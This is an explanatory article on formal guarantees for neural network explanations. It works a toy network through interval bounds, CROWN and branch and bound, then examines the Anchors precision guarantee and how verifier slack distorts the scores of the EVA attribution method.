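# Formal guarantees for explanations of neural networks: what exhaustive coverage of a perturbation set does and does not establish

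## Attribution scores, perturbation sets and network verifiers

A neural network classifier takes in a list of numbers, such as the pixel values of a photograph, passes them through layers of simple arithmetic and returns one score for each class. It predicts the class with the highest score. Anyone who has the network can inspect its weights, but there may be millions, and a user can rarely work out from them why a particular photograph was classified as "dog". Explanation methods are meant to help with this. A common kind produces an attribution, which gives each input feature (a pixel, a patch of an image, a column in a table) a score meant to show how much it mattered to the network's output.

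Many attribution methods change part of the input, run the network again and record the effect on its scores. *Don't Lie to Me! Robust and Efficient Explainability with Verified Perturbation Analysis* (Fel, Ducoffe and colleagues, 2022) describes occlusion as covering one region of an image at a time and RISE as covering several at once. LIME cuts the image into segments, switches random selections of them off and fits a simple linear model to the results. These methods test only a small fraction of the possible changes. An image cut into 64 segments has 2^64 on/off combinations, more than 10^19, and a computer running the network a million times a second would need over half a million years to test them all.

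The untried changes clearly matter for some networks. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, show an image of a handwritten eight whose pixels may each shift by up to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. A standard search with 200 steps and ten random restarts found no misclassified version, but an exhaustive search over the same range found one that the network classified as a two. The failed search followed the network's gradients, so it was far better aimed than random sampling. Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models*, describe a similar problem in networks that add up a separate small function for each feature. Users normally read such a model by plotting each function at sampled points, and the plot can miss a dip deep enough to change the classification.

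### Perturbation sets and the margin

When a method scores features by changing them, the resulting claims are about a particular set of changed inputs, called the perturbation set, even if that set is never stated. For LIME on 64 segments, it is the 2^64 on/off combinations. The standard choice in work on formal guarantees is a ball of radius ε (epsilon) around the input x, which contains every input x + δ whose change δ has size at most ε. Size is most commonly measured by the maximum norm, which allows each feature to move up or down by at most ε, independently of the others, so the "ball" is a box.

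Exhaustive coverage means that a computed bound or verdict holds for every input in the perturbation set, including those never run through the network. A box of real numbers contains infinitely many inputs, so sampling cannot cover them all.

Verifiers usually bound the margin, which is another class's score minus the predicted class's score, where the predicted class is always the one the network assigns to the original input. The prediction is unchanged while the margin is negative and has changed once it is positive. With more than two classes, the largest margin determines whether the prediction changes. Several of the papers discussed here subtract in the opposite order and look for a minimum instead of a maximum, which only flips the signs.

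### What a verifier proves

A verifier is a program that proves statements about a network's outputs for all inputs in a set. A typical query is whether the margin stays below zero everywhere in a given ball. The verifier may prove that it does, find a counterexample, or give up. In *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, Bunel, Turkaslan and colleagues (2017) count a result as a proof only if it rules out every possible counterexample, which a search that fails to find one does not do.

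A verifier is sound if its positive verdicts and bounds are always true. It is exact, or "complete" in the literature, if it is sound and also settles every query given enough time. An unsound verifier gives no guarantee, but a sound verifier that is not exact is still useful because any verdict it reaches can be trusted. Soundness and exactness are properties of the mathematics, and rounding errors on a real computer can break them.

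Inexact verifiers compute an upper bound on the margin, a number that it provably never exceeds anywhere in the ball, instead of its true maximum. The difference between the bound and the true maximum is the slack, which Boetius, Bassan and colleagues (2026) call the approximation error in *Verified SHAP*, a paper on bounding Shapley values. Slack never makes a proof false, but it can prevent the verifier from finding one. If the bound is above zero, the true maximum could be above or below zero, so the user can't tell whether the prediction can change.

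### A small network to compute with

The following network is a toy made for this text, and it has no counterpart in the literature. It has two inputs, d1 and d2. The input to explain is (0, 0), and the perturbation set lets each of the two range over [−1, 1], which is a maximum-norm ball with ε = 1. There are three hidden units:

- a = ReLU(d1)
- b = ReLU(d1), a duplicate of a
- h = ReLU(1 + d2)

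ReLU is the function max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The predicted class's score is 2.5 + 2b, and the other class's score is 2a + h. At (0, 0) these scores are 2.5 and 1, so the margin, which is the other class's score minus the predicted class's, is −1.5.

Since a and b are always equal, they cancel in the margin, leaving h − 2.5. The largest value h can take is 2, at d2 = 1, so the margin never rises above −0.5 and the prediction cannot change anywhere in the set. Changing d1 moves both scores by the same amount, so it has no effect on which one is higher. The network is small enough to work all this out by hand, and the useful question is how much of it a verifier recovers.

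### Passing bounds through the layers

Interval propagation is the simplest way to compute bounds. Start with a lower limit l and an upper limit u for every input, and push the limits through the network one layer at a time. For a linear layer, with weight matrix W and constant terms c, Gowal and colleagues write each interval as a midpoint μ = (l + u)/2 and a radius r = (u − l)/2. Then

new midpoint = Wμ + c

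new radius = |W|r

where |W| is the matrix with all its minus signs removed. The new limits are the midpoint minus the radius and the midpoint plus the radius. A ReLU never decreases as its input grows, so it is enough to apply it to both ends: [l, u] becomes [max(0, l), max(0, u)].

In the example, d1 lies in [−1, 1], so a and b each lie in [0, 1]. The quantity 1 + d2 has midpoint 1 and radius 1, so h lies in [0, 2]. The predicted class's score 2.5 + 2b then lies in [2.5, 4.5], and the other class's score 2a + h lies in [0, 4]. In the worst case these intervals allow, the other class scores 4 and the predicted class scores 2.5, so the bound on the margin is 4 − 2.5 = 1.5. Because this bound is positive, it doesn't rule out a change in the predicted class. The true maximum is −0.5, so the slack is 2.

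The bound is loose because the intervals do not capture the fact that a and b are always equal. Each interval is correct on its own, but together they allow a = 1 with b = 0, which no input produces. Gowal and colleagues reduce this kind of looseness by folding the subtraction into the last layer, so that the program bounds the margin directly. Here that means bounding 2a − 2b + h − 2.5, which again gives 2 − 0 + 2 − 2.5 = 1.5. If both scores used the same unit a, the first two terms would cancel and the bound would be exactly −0.5. They do not cancel here because the program treats a and b as separate units that can vary independently.

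Linear relaxation keeps more of the connection to the input. The best-known version is CROWN, introduced by Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018) in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*. CROWN leaves a ReLU unchanged if its input z never changes sign over the set, because the ReLU is then already linear. Where z can have either sign, CROWN bounds the ReLU above by the line u(z − l)/(u − l) and below by αz, for any slope α between 0 and 1. It then works backwards from the output, replacing each ReLU by its upper or lower line according to the sign of the weight in front of it, until only a linear function of the input is left. The maximum of such a function over a ball has a simple formula. In the example, the upper line for a is (d1 + 1)/2, the lower line for b is αd1, and h is 1 + d2. Substituting them gives a margin of at most (1 − 2α)d1 + d2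 − 0.5, whose maximum over the box is |1 − 2α| + 0.5. With α at 0 or 1 the bound is 1.5, no better than intervals. With α = 1/2 it drops to 0.5, the lowest any slope gives, so there is still no proof. Zhang and colleagues choose the slope by a rule that keeps the lower line as close as possible to each ReLU taken singly. The rule gives 1 here, which shows that the best slope for one neuron need not be the best for the network.

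Branch and bound removes slack by dividing the problem. When the bound over the whole set is inconclusive, the verifier splits the set into parts and bounds each one. It discards the parts where the margin provably stays below zero and splits the rest again. If it finds an input with a positive margin, that input is a counterexample and the search ends. Bunel and colleagues showed in 2017 that two earlier exact verifiers, Reluplex and Planet, were special cases of this scheme. The sign of a ReLU's input is a natural place to split, as *Fast and Complete* (2020) explains, because the ReLU is a straight line on either side of zero and needs no relaxation. Once every ReLU has a fixed sign, the remaining problem is linear, and standard optimisation solves it with no slack. An exact verifier can therefore use an inexact bounding method, as *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural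 Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) points out for both intervals and CROWN.

For the toy network, one split on the sign of d1 is enough to make the bound exact. When d1 is negative, a and b are both zero. When d1 is positive, both equal d1 and cancel in the linear bounds. The bound is −0.5 in both cases.

| Method | Upper bound on the margin | Slack |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals, the two scores separately | 1.5 | 2 |
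| Intervals, subtraction folded into the last layer | 1.5 | 2 |
| Linear relaxation, lower slope 0 or 1 | 1.5 | 2 |
| Linear relaxation, lower slope 1/2 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Linear relaxation after a split at d1 = 0 | −0.5 | 0 |

The bounding method still matters after the split, because a looser bound means more branches. With plain intervals, the bound on the half where d1 is positive is still 1.5, because a and b again range over [0, 1] separately. Cutting that half into quarters lowers the bound to 0, which leaves a tie possible. The proof requires eighths, which lower the bound to −0.25.

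### The trade between speed and slack

Interval propagation takes about as much computation as running the network twice. CROWN's running time grows polynomially with the size of the network, and Zhang and colleagues computed bounds for networks with more than 10,000 neurons in about a minute on one processor core. They report that Reluplex, which is exact, could take several hours for a network with 300 neurons. Answering such queries exactly for ReLU networks is NP-hard, so no known method avoids exponential time in the worst case, and k ReLUs of undecided sign can require up to 2^k branches.

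In practice, exact methods often avoid the worst case, and they have improved considerably. Bunel, Turkaslan and colleagues (2019), in *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, reported success on convolutional networks with many inputs, where earlier methods frequently failed. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe the current state of the art in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, a report on the yearly competition. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear relaxation on graphics processors with branch and bound, and it tunes the slopes α by gradient ascent instead of fixing them by a rule. It proved 1,982 properties in the main track, while a deliberately simple entry that used CROWN-style bounds without branching proved 544. This gap probably overstates the benefit of branching, because the simple tool took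 part in 17 benchmarks and the winner in 24, and the designers of several benchmarks had removed the queries that plain CROWN could already prove.

The largest network in the competition has 138 million parameters, but its benchmark is further from everyday use than that size suggests, because it consists of only 18 queries, some of which perturb a single pixel. A query's difficulty depends on the perturbation set and the network's training as well as its size. One benchmark in the same report uses six image classifiers trained specifically to be provably robust. With a limit of 1,000 seconds per query, α,β-CROWN timed out on 2,994 of 60,000 queries about these networks, and on 14.33% of the queries about one of them.

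Training can also reduce slack. Gowal and colleagues included the interval bound in the training objective, and the resulting networks had much less slack than ordinary ones. On handwritten digits with ε = 0.1, they cut the verified error rate, the share of test images without a proof of correct classification, from the previous best of 3.67% to 2.23%. Slack therefore depends on both the verifier and the network, so a method that gives tight bounds on a network trained for it may give useless ones on an ordinary network that someone wants to explain.

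Long verification times are a bigger problem for explanations, which usually take many queries. Scoring 64 image segments with one query each, at 1,000 seconds a query, would take close to 18 hours for a single image. In EVA, their verifier-based attribution method, Fel and colleagues use bound propagation without branching and accept the looser bounds that result.

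## What it means for an explanation to carry a guarantee

A verifier proves statements, so an explanation can carry a guarantee only after someone specifies what it means. A heatmap over a photograph is a grid of numbers that can be interpreted in several ways. A score of 0.8 on a dog's ear could mean that covering the ear lowers the "dog" score by 0.8, that no permitted change to the ear raises the margin by more than 0.8, or only that the ear ranks above the grass behind it. Proving one of these doesn't establish the others. A list of features such as "ear and snout" must also be turned into a statement, for instance that the prediction stays the same as long as the ear and snout do.

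A guarantee therefore belongs to a claim, and stating one takes five items. For the toy network, whose margin never rises above −0.5, they are:

1. The claim: the predicted class does not change.
2. The inputs it ranges over: every pair (d1, d2) with both values in [−1, 1].
3. Its strength: the claim holds for all of these inputs. Weaker guarantees hold for most inputs, or with a stated confidence, or both.
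4. Its assumptions: the arithmetic is exact, and the network in the proof is the network in use.
5. Who can check it: anyone who has the weights, in this case with pencil and paper.

Strength needs the most care. Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026), in *Unifying Formal Explanations*, set the two main versions side by side. Let f be the classifier, x the input to explain and S a set of features held at their values in x. The strict version requires f to return f(x) however the remaining features vary. The probabilistic version draws an input z from a distribution D and requires

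Pr( f(z) = f(x) | z agrees with x on S ) ≥ τ

for some threshold τ. Izza, Ignatiev and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Precise, Succinct and Efficient Explanations for Decision Trees*, give a small example with three features and 32 possible inputs. Holding features 1 and 3 fixes the tree's prediction outright. Holding feature 3 alone leaves 16 inputs, and the tree keeps its prediction on 15 of them, so feature 3 passes at any threshold up to 0.9375.

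The main attraction of the weaker guarantee is that it allows a shorter explanation, since the strict version can require so many features that the explanation is no longer informative. But "15 out of 16" treats all 16 inputs as equally likely. If the one exception accounts for most of the inputs seen in practice, the same explanation is wrong most of the time. "For most inputs" is only defined relative to a distribution over the inputs, so item 2 has to include that distribution.

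*Automated Explanation Selection for Scientific Discovery* (Iser, 2024) describes how a logical guarantee can be checked. A logic solver writes out its proof step by step, and a separate, formally verified program checks the steps. Checking takes time polynomial in the length of the proof, though the proof can be exponentially long. The user no longer has to trust the solver but still has to trust the translation of the model into logic, and Iser makes the conclusions conditional on that translation being accurate. A statistical guarantee is easier to check, because the checker can draw fresh inputs from the same distribution and run the network without seeing its weights.

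### The search and its result

Showing that a search missed nothing establishes a fact about the procedure. It does not by itself show that the features in an explanation fix the network's prediction, though the two claims are easy to confuse. For example, interval propagation on the toy network covers every perturbation in the set, but its bound of 1.5 is not enough to determine whether the prediction can change.

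A user could guess a set of features without searching, and a verifier could then prove that the set fixes the prediction. The proof would be valid, but it would give no reason to think that the guess was the smallest such set.

### The Anchors guarantee

*Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) introduced a method whose guarantee is explicit enough to examine part by part. An anchor is a rule made up of a few conditions on the input. When those conditions hold, the classifier almost always gives the same answer. In one example, a sentiment classifier labels "This movie is not bad" as positive, and the anchor is the presence of the words "not" and "bad". The method only runs the classifier and does not inspect its weights.

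Let A be a rule that the input x satisfies, D a distribution of changed inputs, and D(z|A) the same distribution restricted to inputs that satisfy A. The precision of the rule is

prec(A) = E over D(z|A) of [ 1 if f(z) = f(x), otherwise 0 ]

which is the share of such inputs that receive the original prediction. The target is a precision of at least τ = 0.95. Computing the precision exactly is intractable for an arbitrary classifier and distribution, so the method estimates it by sampling and promises

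P( prec(A) ≥ τ ) ≥ 1 − δ

with δ = 0.05, where δ is now a probability of failure and no longer a change to the input. The two numbers do different jobs. The threshold τ allows the rule to be wrong on up to 5% of the inputs that satisfy it. The δ allows a further 5% chance that the samples were misleading and the rule falls short of 95%. *Nothing Else Matters* (2016), a forerunner of the method, calls this kind of guarantee "probably approximately correct", and *MAnchors* (2025) still states it in the same form.

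The search starts from an empty rule and adds one condition at a time. In each round it samples the most promising candidates until it can identify the best ones with confidence. It then samples a chosen rule until the confidence interval for its precision lies entirely above or below τ. Among the rules above τ, it chooses the one that applies to the largest share of D. Ribeiro and colleagues call this share "coverage", a different sense of the word from exhaustive coverage. The search procedure also guarantees that, with high probability, the candidates kept in a round are within 0.1 of the best available precision. This guarantee applies to each round separately, so it doesn't establish that the final rule is the best of all possible rules.

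What D contains depends on the kind of data. For tables, Ribeiro and colleagues fix the features named in the rule and sample the rest of the row from a validation set. For text, they swap the other words for similar ones with the same part of speech. For images, they keep the parts named in the rule and lay another picture over the rest, which they admit is "quite unrealistic". According to *Understanding Post-hoc Explainers* (2023), the software's default for text replaces words with a placeholder for "unknown word", so a user who doesn't change the setting gets a guarantee about sentences containing placeholders.

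The guarantee held fairly well by its own standard when Ribeiro and colleagues tested it on three tabular datasets, about income, re-arrest after prison and loans, with three classifiers each. The rules' average precision on held-out test rows ranged from 93.4% to 99.7%.

### Counting the inputs instead

Narodytska, Shrotri and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing Heuristic Machine Learning Explanations with Model Counting*, checked the precision figures by another route. On the same three datasets they trained binarized networks, whose weights and activations take only the values −1 and 1. A network of this kind translates into a logical formula, here with up to 290,000 clauses. They combined it with one formula for the rule and another for the valid inputs, so that each solution corresponds to a valid input that satisfies the rule. A program that counts solutions can then work out

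precision = (solutions with the original prediction) / (all solutions)

For 300 inputs per dataset, Anchors reported an average precision above 0.99. When Narodytska and colleagues counted the inputs that satisfied each rule, the share for which the rule held was lower than the reported precision by an average of 0.34 for income, 0.25 for re-arrest and 0.13 for loans. The income rules therefore held for roughly 65% of the inputs that satisfied them. The gaps shrank to 0.20, 0.21 and 0.08 when the count included only inputs that differed from the original in at most half of the remaining features.

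The counting program is approximate too, and its formal guarantee is weak. With probability 0.8, each count is within a factor of 1.8 of the truth, so a ratio of two counts could be off by a factor of more than three. The guarantee alone would not establish any of these gaps. Narodytska and colleagues rely instead on earlier measurements in which the counter's actual error was about 0.037. An error that small would not turn a true share of 0.99 into 0.65.

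Narodytska and colleagues conclude that Anchors' estimates are unrealistically high on several datasets, and Iser repeats this conclusion, but their count gives every combination of feature values the same weight. A never-married husband therefore matters as much as the most common profile in the data, whereas Anchors samples rows from a validation set, where such people hardly occur. The count doesn't show that Anchors' guarantee fails, because that guarantee applies to a different distribution. Narodytska and colleagues also note that ordinary random sampling would have measured the unrestricted share efficiently, which suggests that the gap comes mostly from the choice of inputs and has little to do with whether they are counted or sampled.

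The toy network shows the same effect if the range of d2 is widened from [−1, 1] to [−2, 2]. The prediction changes once d2 exceeds 1.5. Suppose that 98% of the data have d2 in [−1, 1] and the other 2% are spread evenly over the rest of the range. A quarter of that 2% lies above 1.5, so the empty rule, which imposes no conditions, has a precision of 99.5% and passes easily. If d2 is instead uniform over [−2, 2], one eighth of the inputs lie above 1.5 and the rule's precision drops to 87.5%. The rule "d2 = 0" has a precision of 100% under both distributions, because d1 never affects the prediction. A guarantee for all inputs in a set depends on which inputs the set contains, but not on how they are weighted.

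Izza and colleagues tested the role of the distribution by running Anchors with a precision target of 95%, once with samples from the training data and once with uniform samples. They used decision trees, for which they could compute the exact precision over uniformly weighted inputs.

| Dataset | Uniform precision, rules from training data (%) | Uniform precision, rules from uniform samples (%) |
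|---|---|---|
| adult (income) | 76.8 | 93.7 |
| dermatology | 32.9 | 87.2 |
| kr-vs-kp (chess endgames) | 69.4 | 97.3 |
| letter | 71.3 | 66.3 |
| soybean | 33.6 | 75.0 |
| spambase | 63.3 | 65.3 |
| texture | 32.2 | 31.6 |

Matching the distributions helped a lot on four datasets and hardly at all on the other three. Only one result reached the target, so the distribution clearly doesn't explain all of the shortfall. Izza and colleagues point out that the Anchors software can generate samples outside the distribution the user supplies. They also measured precision with each named feature held at its exact value, whereas an anchor may allow a range, which could explain some of the difference.

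A stricter test is whether a rule has any exceptions. *On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva, 2019) applies this test to rules that Anchors produced for boosted trees, which add up the scores of many small decision trees. In one example, the model classifies a pit viper as a reptile, and Anchors explains this by the absence of hair, milk, teeth and fins. A toad in the same dataset meets all four conditions, but the model classifies it as an amphibian. Exceptions existed for 80.5% of the income rules, 99.4% of the re-arrest rules and 3.0% of the loan rules. A rule with a 95% target may have exceptions, so these figures don't contradict Anchors either. They do show that a reader who takes "for most" as "for all" can often be wrong, and that how often varies widely between datasets.

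Descriptions of Anchors can make its guarantee sound broader than it is. Ribeiro and colleagues call anchors "by construction faithful". *Multi-criteria Rank-based Aggregation for Explainable AI* (2025) gives the precision formula with its threshold, but also says that Anchors guarantees conditions that are "faithful to the model's behavior". The formula supports only the narrower claim that a high share of predictions match under the distribution D. *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations* (2022) makes this dependence on the distribution explicit by treating precision as a measure of "sufficiency" relative to it.

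### From coverage to faithfulness

The Anchors guarantee allows for exceptions in 5% of the perturbation set and a 5% chance of unlucky samples. Exhaustive coverage removes both allowances, because a sound verifier that proves a prediction is fixed over the set rules out every exception without sampling. Four further premises are needed to conclude that an explanation built on such a proof is faithful, meaning that it agrees with how the network produces its output.

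1. The bounds hold for the network that runs. The proof is about a mathematical function, while the user's predictions come from a program on a particular machine.
2. The score reflects the network and not the slack. If a method computes its scores from a verifier's bounds, differences between features have to come from the network's behaviour and not from the verifier being looser for some features than for others.
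3. The perturbation set contains the relevant inputs. The proof about the toy network covers d2 only up to 1, and the prediction changes at d2 = 1.6. Whether that matters depends on whether the user cares about inputs like 1.6.
4. The certified property is what the user means by an explanation. A verifier certifies something specific, such as a limit on how far the margin can rise. Users may want something else, and they differ among themselves. Schuster and Boge (2025), in *How can we trust opaque systems?*, observe that a researcher debugging a model needs more faithful detail than someone deciding whether to trust a single prediction. Ribeiro and colleagues judged explanations by whether people could use them to predict the model's output on new inputs.

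If any of these premises is false, the proof of coverage still stands, but the faithfulness of the explanation no longer follows from it.

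## Scoring pixels after an exhaustive search: the EVA method

EVA (Explaining using Verified perturbation Analysis) is an attribution method that computes its scores from a verifier's bounds. Fel and colleagues present it as the first explanation method guaranteed to explore its entire set of perturbations, and on small networks the bounds cover the whole set. But each score is the difference between two bounds, and the guarantee on the bounds doesn't apply to that difference.

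### From bounds to a heatmap

EVA treats a group of pixels as important if small changes to it can strongly affect the network's decision. To measure this, Fel and colleagues use the largest margin that any input in the perturbation set can reach, which they call the adversarial overlap. For an input x with predicted class c, and a set B of permitted changes δ, it is

M(B) = max over δ in B and c′ ≠ c of [ f_c′(x + δ) − f_c(x + δ) ]

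where f_c is the network's score for class c. The further M(B) lies above zero, the larger the lead that another class can gain.

Computing M(B) exactly takes too long for most networks, so EVA replaces it with an upper bound. A verifier finds a ceiling for the score of every other class and a floor for the score of the predicted class, and EVA subtracts the floor from the highest ceiling:

U(B) = max over c′ ≠ c of [ ceiling on f_c′ ] − [ floor on f_c ]

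To score a group of pixels u, such as the square that contains a dog's head, the program computes this bound again over B_u, the part of B in which the pixels of u keep their original values. The score is the drop between the two:

EVA(u) = U(B) − U(B_u)

Fel and colleagues divide each image into a 12-by-12 grid and score each of the 144 cells. U(B) is the same for every cell, so one heatmap takes 145 bounds, and a graphics processor can compute many of them in parallel.

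EVA fixes one group of features and varies the rest, whereas many methods vary one group and fix the rest, so EVA's score can reflect interactions between features. Suppose the margin is d1 + d2 − 1.5, with both features in [−1, 1]. Moving either feature alone raises the margin to −0.5 at most, while moving both can raise it to 0.5 and change the prediction. A method that frees one feature at a time finds no change of class. EVA with exact maxima gives each feature a score of 1, because fixing either one lowers the maximum margin from 0.5 to −0.5 and prevents the change. Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues note in *FAME* (2026) that two features can be irrelevant individually but critical together.

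Redundant features cause the opposite problem. If the margin is max(d1, d2) − 0.5, either feature can change the prediction on its own. Fixing d1 leaves the maximum margin at 0.5 because varying d2 can still produce it, and the same is true when d2 is fixed. Both features therefore score 0 even when the maxima are exact, and a user who reads 0 as "unimportant" would be wrong about both.

### What the bounds prove

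If U(B) is at or below zero, no input in the set gives another class a higher score than the predicted one, though a bound of exactly zero leaves room for a tie. The same reasoning applies to U(B_u). If it is at or below zero, the class cannot change while u keeps its values, so u is a sufficient subset.Slack never makes these proofs false. The colours of a heatmap, however, come from the scores, and slack can make those wrong. Write s(B) for the slack in U(B), so that U(B) = M(B) + s(B). Then

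EVA(u) = [ M(B) − M(B_u) ] + [ s(B) − s(B_u) ]

The first bracket is the true drop in the largest margin, which the score is supposed to measure. The second bracket depends on the verifier. It is positive if the verifier's bound is looser with u free and negative if it is looser with u fixed, so the score can be above or below the true drop.

The toy network from the first section shows how large the effect can be. Its margin is 2a − 2b + h − 2.5, where a and b both equal ReLU(d1), so feature 1 does not change the margin.

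| Bounding method | U(B), both features free | U with feature 1 fixed | U with feature 2 fixed | Score of feature 1 | Score of feature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals, the two scores separately (as in EVA) | 1.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 2 | 1 |
| Joint linear bound on the margin, lower slope 1/2 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Exact search | −0.5 | −0.5 | −1.5 | 0 | 1 |

All three methods cover every input in the set, yet one ranks feature 1 first, one gives a tie, and only the exact search shows that feature 1 is irrelevant to the margin. Treating a and b as independent adds a slack of 2. This slack disappears when d1 is fixed at 0, because both units are then 0, so all of it is included in feature 1's score. Feature 2 gets the right score even from the intervals, but only because the slack is 2 whether d2 is free or fixed, and so cancels.

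Slack can also hide an important feature. In a different network, the predicted class always scores 1.5 and the other class scores min(1, e + a − b), where e = ReLU(d2) and a and b are as before. (One more ReLU provides the cap, since min(1, z) = 1 − ReLU(1 − z).) Only d2 affects the margin, and raising it to 1 lifts the margin from −1.5 to −0.5. The interval bound over the full set is also −0.5, so it has no slack and proves that the prediction cannot change. With d2 fixed, however, the intervals still allow a − b to reach 1, so the bound stays at −0.5 and feature 2 scores 0.

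Fel and colleagues also draw maps for classes that the network did not predict. They restrict c′ to the chosen class and compute one score over changes that only raise pixel values and another over changes that only lower them. The difference between the scores indicates whether raising or lowering a pixel favours that class. For an image of a 4 and the target class 9, the map marks where to add a stroke and where to remove one. Each value now combines four upper bounds, any of which can be loose. With separate intervals on the toy network, feature 1 scores 2 for upward changes and 0 for downward changes, so a reader would wrongly conclude that raising d1 favours the other class.

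Boumazouza and colleagues bound the margin as a single quantity with one linear function, which removes part of the slack. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses a similar step inside transformers, where attention scores determine how much the network draws on each position in its input. Two scores for the same position share a term, and subtracting them before computing the bound cancels it. But a joint bound does not always solve the problem. On the toy network, CROWN's own rule selects a lower slope of 1, and with that slope the joint linear bound again gives scores of 2 and 1.

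### Bounding the drop from both sides

A certified statement about the true drop requires lower bounds too. Let L(B) be any number that M(B) provably reaches or exceeds. Then

L(B) − U(B_u) ≤ M(B) − M(B_u) ≤ U(B) − L(B_u)

The margin at any input in the set is a lower bound on the maximum margin over the set, so lower bounds are easy to get by random sampling or a gradient-based attack. Neither method gives an upper bound. The true drop is never negative because B_u is part of B, so 0 can replace a negative lower bound on the drop.

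On the toy network, the input (0, 1) has a margin of −0.5. It belongs to the full set and to the part where d1 is fixed, so −0.5 is a lower bound for both. With d2 fixed, the original input supplies −1.5. Combining these values with the separate interval bounds gives

feature 1: from −0.5 − (−0.5) = 0 to 1.5 − (−0.5) = 2

feature 2: from −0.5 − 0.5 = −1, raised to 0, to 1.5 − (−1.5) = 3

The true drops therefore lie in [0, 2] and [0, 3]. These ranges contain the true values, 0 and 1, but they don't support any ranking. EVA's scores of 2 and 1 look far more definite, though they come from the same upper bounds.

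A user who only wants to know which feature matters more doesn't need M(B), because it appears in both drops and cancels. The more important feature is the one that leaves the lower maximum when fixed. With feature 1 fixed, the maximum is −0.5. With feature 2 fixed, the intervals place it between −1.5 and 0.5, which doesn't settle the order. The joint linear bound with slope 1/2 puts it at −0.5 or below, which proves that feature 2 matters at least as much as feature 1. Cutting the half of the set where d1 is positive into quarters lowers the interval bound to −1, which proves that feature 2 matters more. Splitting the set until the features separate can therefore be enough to rank them without an exact search.

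Fel and colleagues do not compute such ranges. Computing them would require an attack or a set of samples for each of the 144 cells, in addition to the verifier's bound. If the attack missed the true maximum, the range would be wider but still correct.

### The optimality theorem

Fel and colleagues prove that EVA ranks features optimally under the Robustness-S_r metric, given "reasonable assumptions" (Theorem C.6). The metric measures how far the highest-ranked features must move to change the prediction while all other features stay fixed. A shorter distance means a better ranking.

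The proof assumes a single nearest adversarial input and sets the radius of B to its distance from the original, so the ball contains exactly one input that changes the class. Fixing any feature in which the two inputs differ removes the adversarial input from the set, so the largest margin falls and the feature gets a positive score. Fixing any other feature leaves the adversarial input in the set, so that feature scores zero. The features that differ therefore rank ahead of all others. Once they are all free to vary, the set includes the nearest adversarial input, and no other ranking can do better from that point on.

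Every step of this argument uses the exact maximum M, but EVA computes U. If distance in the toy network is Euclidean and a tie counts as a change, the nearest adversarial input is (0, 1.5), which differs from the original only in feature 2. Over the ball of radius 1.5, exact maxima give features 1 and 2 scores of 0 and 1.5, as the theorem predicts. Interval bounds over the same ball give 3 and 1.5, which ranks the irrelevant feature first. Fel and colleagues suggest finding the radius by binary search with a verifier, but if the verifier is inexact, the search can stop at a radius too small for the ball to contain any adversarial input.

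The uniqueness assumption is also more restrictive than it seems. Under the maximum norm, which Fel and colleagues use in their experiments, the toy network's nearest adversarial inputs are all the points with d2 = 1.5 and d1 anywhere from −1.5 to 1.5. The theorem doesn't apply under this norm to any network with a feature that has no effect on the margin, because changing that feature within the radius gives other adversarial inputs at the same distance. The experiments also use a fixed radius instead of the distance to the nearest adversarial input. The theorem is a sound motivation for the score, but it does not certify the heatmaps that the software produces. Fel and colleagues' theorem on the stability of EVA's scores also uses exact maxima.

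### The experiments

Fel and colleagues compared EVA with ten other attribution methods on MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes) and ImageNet (larger photographs). They averaged each result over 500 images. Besides Robustness-S_r, they used three metrics that replace pixels with random values:

- Deletion replaces the highest-scoring pixels first and tracks the class score, which should fall quickly, so lower is better.
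- Insertion starts from random values and restores the highest-scoring pixels first, so higher is better.
- μFidelity takes groups containing 20% of the pixels and correlates each group's total attribution with the fall in the class score when the group is replaced, so higher is better.

Whether such metrics measure faithfulness is disputed, but they do allow comparisons between versions of EVA.

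On the MNIST network, which has five fully connected layers and an accuracy above 98%, EVA ranked first on Deletion, Insertion and μFidelity, with a clear lead on Deletion (.089, against .185 for the next best method). It ranked second on Robustness-S_r, behind Greedy-AS, which searches for important pixels using the same kind of attack as the metric. On CIFAR-10, with a small convolutional network that has 75% accuracy, EVA scored .352 on μFidelity, against .157 for the next best method, but its lead on Deletion was narrow (.164 against .171).

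To test how much the verifier matters, Fel and colleagues then ran EVA on MNIST with four kinds of bounds. They computed the bounds with Airbus' *Decomon*, an open software library that supports each kind and combinations of them. "Forward" bounds propagate linear functions from the input towards the output, whereas interval propagation uses constants. "Backward" is their name for CROWN.

| Measure | Intervals | Forward | Backward | All three combined |
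|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average U(B) | 4.58 | 2.66 | 2.36 | 1.55 |
| μFidelity (higher is better) | .222 | .209 | .274 | .428 |
| Insertion (higher is better) | .588 | .580 | .607 | .736 |
| Deletion (lower is better) | .148 | .150 | .115 | .089 |
| Robustness-S_r (lower is better) | .077 | .078 | .074 | .069 |

Fel and colleagues conclude that tighter bounds yield better explanations, and they expect EVA to improve as verifiers do. The table gives this considerable support, since the tightest method ranks first on all four metrics and the second tightest ranks second. There is also a mathematical reason to expect this pattern. The error in a score is s(B) − s(B_u), and because neither slack can be negative, the size of the error cannot exceed the larger slack. Halving every slack therefore halves the worst possible error, and with no slack the score equals the true drop.

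The exception is the step from intervals to Forward bounds. The true average of M(B) is the same for all four kinds of bounds, so this step removes 1.92 of average slack, more than the other two steps together. But all four metrics get slightly worse. The differences are small and the table gives no measure of spread, so the two versions may well be equally good. Even so, the large reduction in slack brought no visible benefit. Tighter bounds can also make a score less accurate. If tightening lowers the slack in one of the score's two bounds from 2 to 1 and leaves the other at 2, the error in the score grows from 0 to 1.

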